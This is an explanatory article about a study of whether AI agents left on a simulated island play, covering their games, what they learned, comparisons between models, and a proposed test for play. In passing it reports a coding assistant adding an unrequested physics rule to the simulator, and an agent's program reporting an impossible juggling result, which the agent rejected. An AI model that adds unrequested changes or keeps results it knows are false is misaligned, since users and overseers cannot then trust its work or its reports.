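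Agent 9 first tried to climb the Spire and failed. In the second hour it succeeded by using the rock as a step, with two cubes on top. It later spelled its name with 31 cubes. After accidentally throwing the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes in the ring's memory. In another session it mounted the ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop. It also went bowling, with the rock as the ball and ten cubes as the pins. It spent most of the second half of its stay laying out patterns, including several constellations.

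All the agents started from the same position, but the others turned out quite differently. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, the last of them in its final hour. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform, but in each of 25 consecutive hours it laid out a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. It checked its list of earlier figures to avoid repeating one. Some agents also spent time doing nothing, and answered each automatic message with a single full stop.

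### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four patterns that philosophers and biologists, Burghardt among them, have associated with play:

- The agents made up rules and challenges. One put eight cubes in a circle round a monument and set itself to go all the way round by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- They came back to activities and varied them. One agent's game of throw and catch developed over many hours into several kinds of juggling.
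- They used make-believe. One laid out 12 cubes as a clock face and, at four in the afternoon, went to stand where the hour hand should be.
- They pursued goals that served no further purpose, and changed or dropped them easily. One took a last walk among some scattered cubes because it knew that the next reset would clear them away.

Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two cubes. When ten cycles seemed to work, it recorded the success in its diary and built a monument to it. It then tried 50 cycles, and the program reported completing them all in 2.4 seconds.

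The agent noticed that this was impossible. A cube took about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so 50 real cycles should have taken about 130 seconds. The program had mostly been grabbing each cube again just after letting go of it. The agent cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules.

Nobody had asked the agent for a juggling record or would have complained about a false one. It still rejected a result that didn't meet its standard, as the mathematician corrects 365 even though she is only playing. By the definition used here, its goal was to really juggle, not just to write in its diary that it had. But it hardly held this goal lightly. The agent was also running on a programming assistant, so it may have been applying what it had learned from programming, where checking whether a test result is too good to be true is part of the job.

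### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four assignments, each lasting an hour on a fresh island. They gave the same assignments to 13 new agents, which ran the same model but had no notes from the island.

| Assignment | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
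| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | No clear advantage, and two managed only four cubes | No clear advantage, but all managed more than four |

The 12 cubes on the island are enough for only two five-cube towers, so to build a third, an agent has to find out that the rock produces cubes. Ten of the 26 agents built more than two towers. If experience made no difference, eight or more of those ten would be in the experienced group only about 2 per cent of the time.

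The model hadn't changed, so any advantage must have come from the notes. To check this, the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from Agent 2's files. Over five runs, the number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, while its results on the other three assignments stayed about the same. Agent 1 had learned to jump before throwing, which sends a cube much higher. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of one to get a cube onto the Spire. But it then put more objects on the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

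The jumping throw surprised the researchers too. The AI programming assistant that helped them write the simulator had added a rule nobody asked for, that a thrown object keeps some of the thrower's speed. Six agents discovered the throw that this rule made possible.

Notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had falsely written that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. When the researchers deleted this note, the agent built taller towers. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It followed this advice for the rest of its stay and during the assignments.

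These results are better evidence of intelligence than the bees' ball-rolling, because the agents learned about an unfamiliar world and later used what they had learned to reach goals they didn't have at the time. But the newcomers had no experience of any kind, so the comparison shows that 30 hours on the island helped, not that play was the reason. Agents that had spent those hours methodically testing every object might have done better. Agent 12, which laid out more pictures than most, missed one of the most useful facts about the island.

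### Was it really play?

A file in each agent's workspace described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so an agent that explored may just have been following instructions. To check, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of things they did. They also gave the full instructions to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. These ten agents did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground.

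So, at least with Claude Opus 4.7, the description of a curious character was neither sufficient nor necessary for the wide range of activities. This answers most, but not all, of the objection. The researchers compared the agents with the short prompt only on the range of their activities, not on the four signatures or how much they learned. These agents also still had the memory files, whose instructions suggested labelling each entry as a verified fact, a mistake or a hypothesis to test, which gave them some encouragement to come up with hypotheses.

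The automatic message is more of a problem, because every agent received it. The main prompt also told agents not to waste time trading replies with it. The researchers added the hourly resets because agents in earlier trials had become less active after a few hours and often ended up doing nothing. Left entirely alone, the agents might have done nothing for much of the 30 hours.

The runs with other models show that the message alone can't produce play, since the GPT-5.5 agents received it too and spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. But Burghardt requires play to be voluntary, and although the agents chose what to do, the software largely decided that they should do something. Their activity may still be play, but finding out whether they like it would require letting them stop.

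Imitation is another possible explanation, since bowling, wishing wells and memorials all come from human culture, and the model was trained on many stories about people alone on islands. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for what the agents in the 2025 study did. Cloos and colleagues reply that their agents can't have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that helped them later.

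This rules out copying in the narrow sense, but not something more like acting. An actor improvising the part of a castaway on an unfamiliar stage also has to notice where the furniture is. Comparing Claude with the other models doesn't help much in deciding whether it was acting. They had presumably read many of the same stories, so reading them isn't enough to produce this behavior, but Anthropic's further training may have made Claude better at acting the part of a playful character.

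Behavior learned by imitation can still be play, since children learn bowling from other people too. It depends on whether the agent now has the goals of the game. The agent in the juggling episode seems to have had them, because someone who only wanted to look like a juggler could have kept the record.

The scores for play have a different weakness. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read the records of three Claude models, picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on the four signatures. Opus 4.7's total was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The researchers added up every episode's scores, so an agent with ten episodes rated 60 would get 600, while one with two episodes rated 100 would get 200. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how much each model did in the ten hours compared.

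The judge wasn't told which model it was assessing and could count only actions that visibly affected the island, so an agent couldn't score points just by talking about games. But the judge was itself a Claude model assessing other Claude models, and it checked for these four signatures without checking for other explanations of the same behaviour. This leaves its scores open to doubt. Scoring more runs in the same way can't remove that doubt, though using human raters could. The learning results don't have this problem because they depend on counts of towers and objects.

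None of the comparisons provides evidence of enjoyment, and Cloos and colleagues leave that question open. The file describing Agent 10's character said that swearing was fine and suggested the words "HOLY SHIT", so the agent may not have been expressing delight when it wrote them after its juggling first seemed to work.

Models' reports of their own experience are unreliable. Szeider asked the six models to rate the experience of the agent in each run on a scale from 1, for none, to 10, for something as rich as a human's. Each model continued from the agent's record, so it was in effect rating that experience as its own. The same record could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. On average, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 gave their own runs a 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs 8.3.

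The case for feeling is stronger in the bees, although they cannot report it. Besides their preference for a colour, there is some independent evidence that bees have states resembling emotions. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* describes experiments in which bees responded more hopefully to an ambiguous signal after a surprise reward, and more warily after a simulated attack by a predator. The hopeful response depended on dopamine, a chemical also involved in reward in mammals. Nobody has comparable evidence about the agents on the island. A researcher could let an agent choose between an island with loose objects and one where everything is fixed, but choosing the loose objects would show only a preference, not a feeling.

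### Offering the agent a short cut

The children's experiments suggest a better test of whether an agent plays. In one session, a researcher could put a cube on the island's ground and ask the agent to help get it onto a platform. In a second, she would ask the agent to play a game that gets the cube onto the platform. In a third, she would make no request, not mention play, and give the agent a command it could use to end the session at any time. All three sessions would omit the automatic messages and the file about a curious character.

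She could then measure waste without a language model as judge:

waste = commands used ÷ fewest commands that would do the job

Suppose the fewest possible is 10. An agent that uses 11 when it is helping has a score of 1.1. When it is playing, it decides that it mustn't touch the ground, and takes 40 commands, so its score is 4. But if nobody could keep to that rule in fewer than 36 commands, its score under its own rule is 40 ÷ 36, which is about 1.1 again. Comparing the three figures would separate an agent that plays from one that is merely clumsy:

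| Agent | Waste when helping | Waste when playing | Waste under its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | 1.1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Is clumsy | 4 | 4 | – |
| Treats the game as an errand | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |

The agent would have to write down its rule before it started, because otherwise the researcher could make up a rule afterwards to fit whatever the agent did. The agent that jumped round its monument would have passed this part, because it announced beforehand that it would try to complete the circle without landing.

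Halfway through, the researcher could add a lever that immediately puts the cube on the platform, and tell the agent about it. An agent that is helping should pull the lever, while one that is playing should leave it alone until the game is over, as the mathematician would turn down a program that listed all her palindromes. An agent that refused the lever even when helping would probably be carrying cubes out of habit.

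The session without a request matters most, because an agent told to play may only imitate playing. If the agent took the short cut on errands but set itself a hard rule when nobody had asked for anything and it could have stopped at any time, neither the instructions nor the loop would explain its behaviour. Stories about people at play in its training data still might explain it. To test that, a developer would have to train a model on writing without such stories, and it would be hard to find them all.
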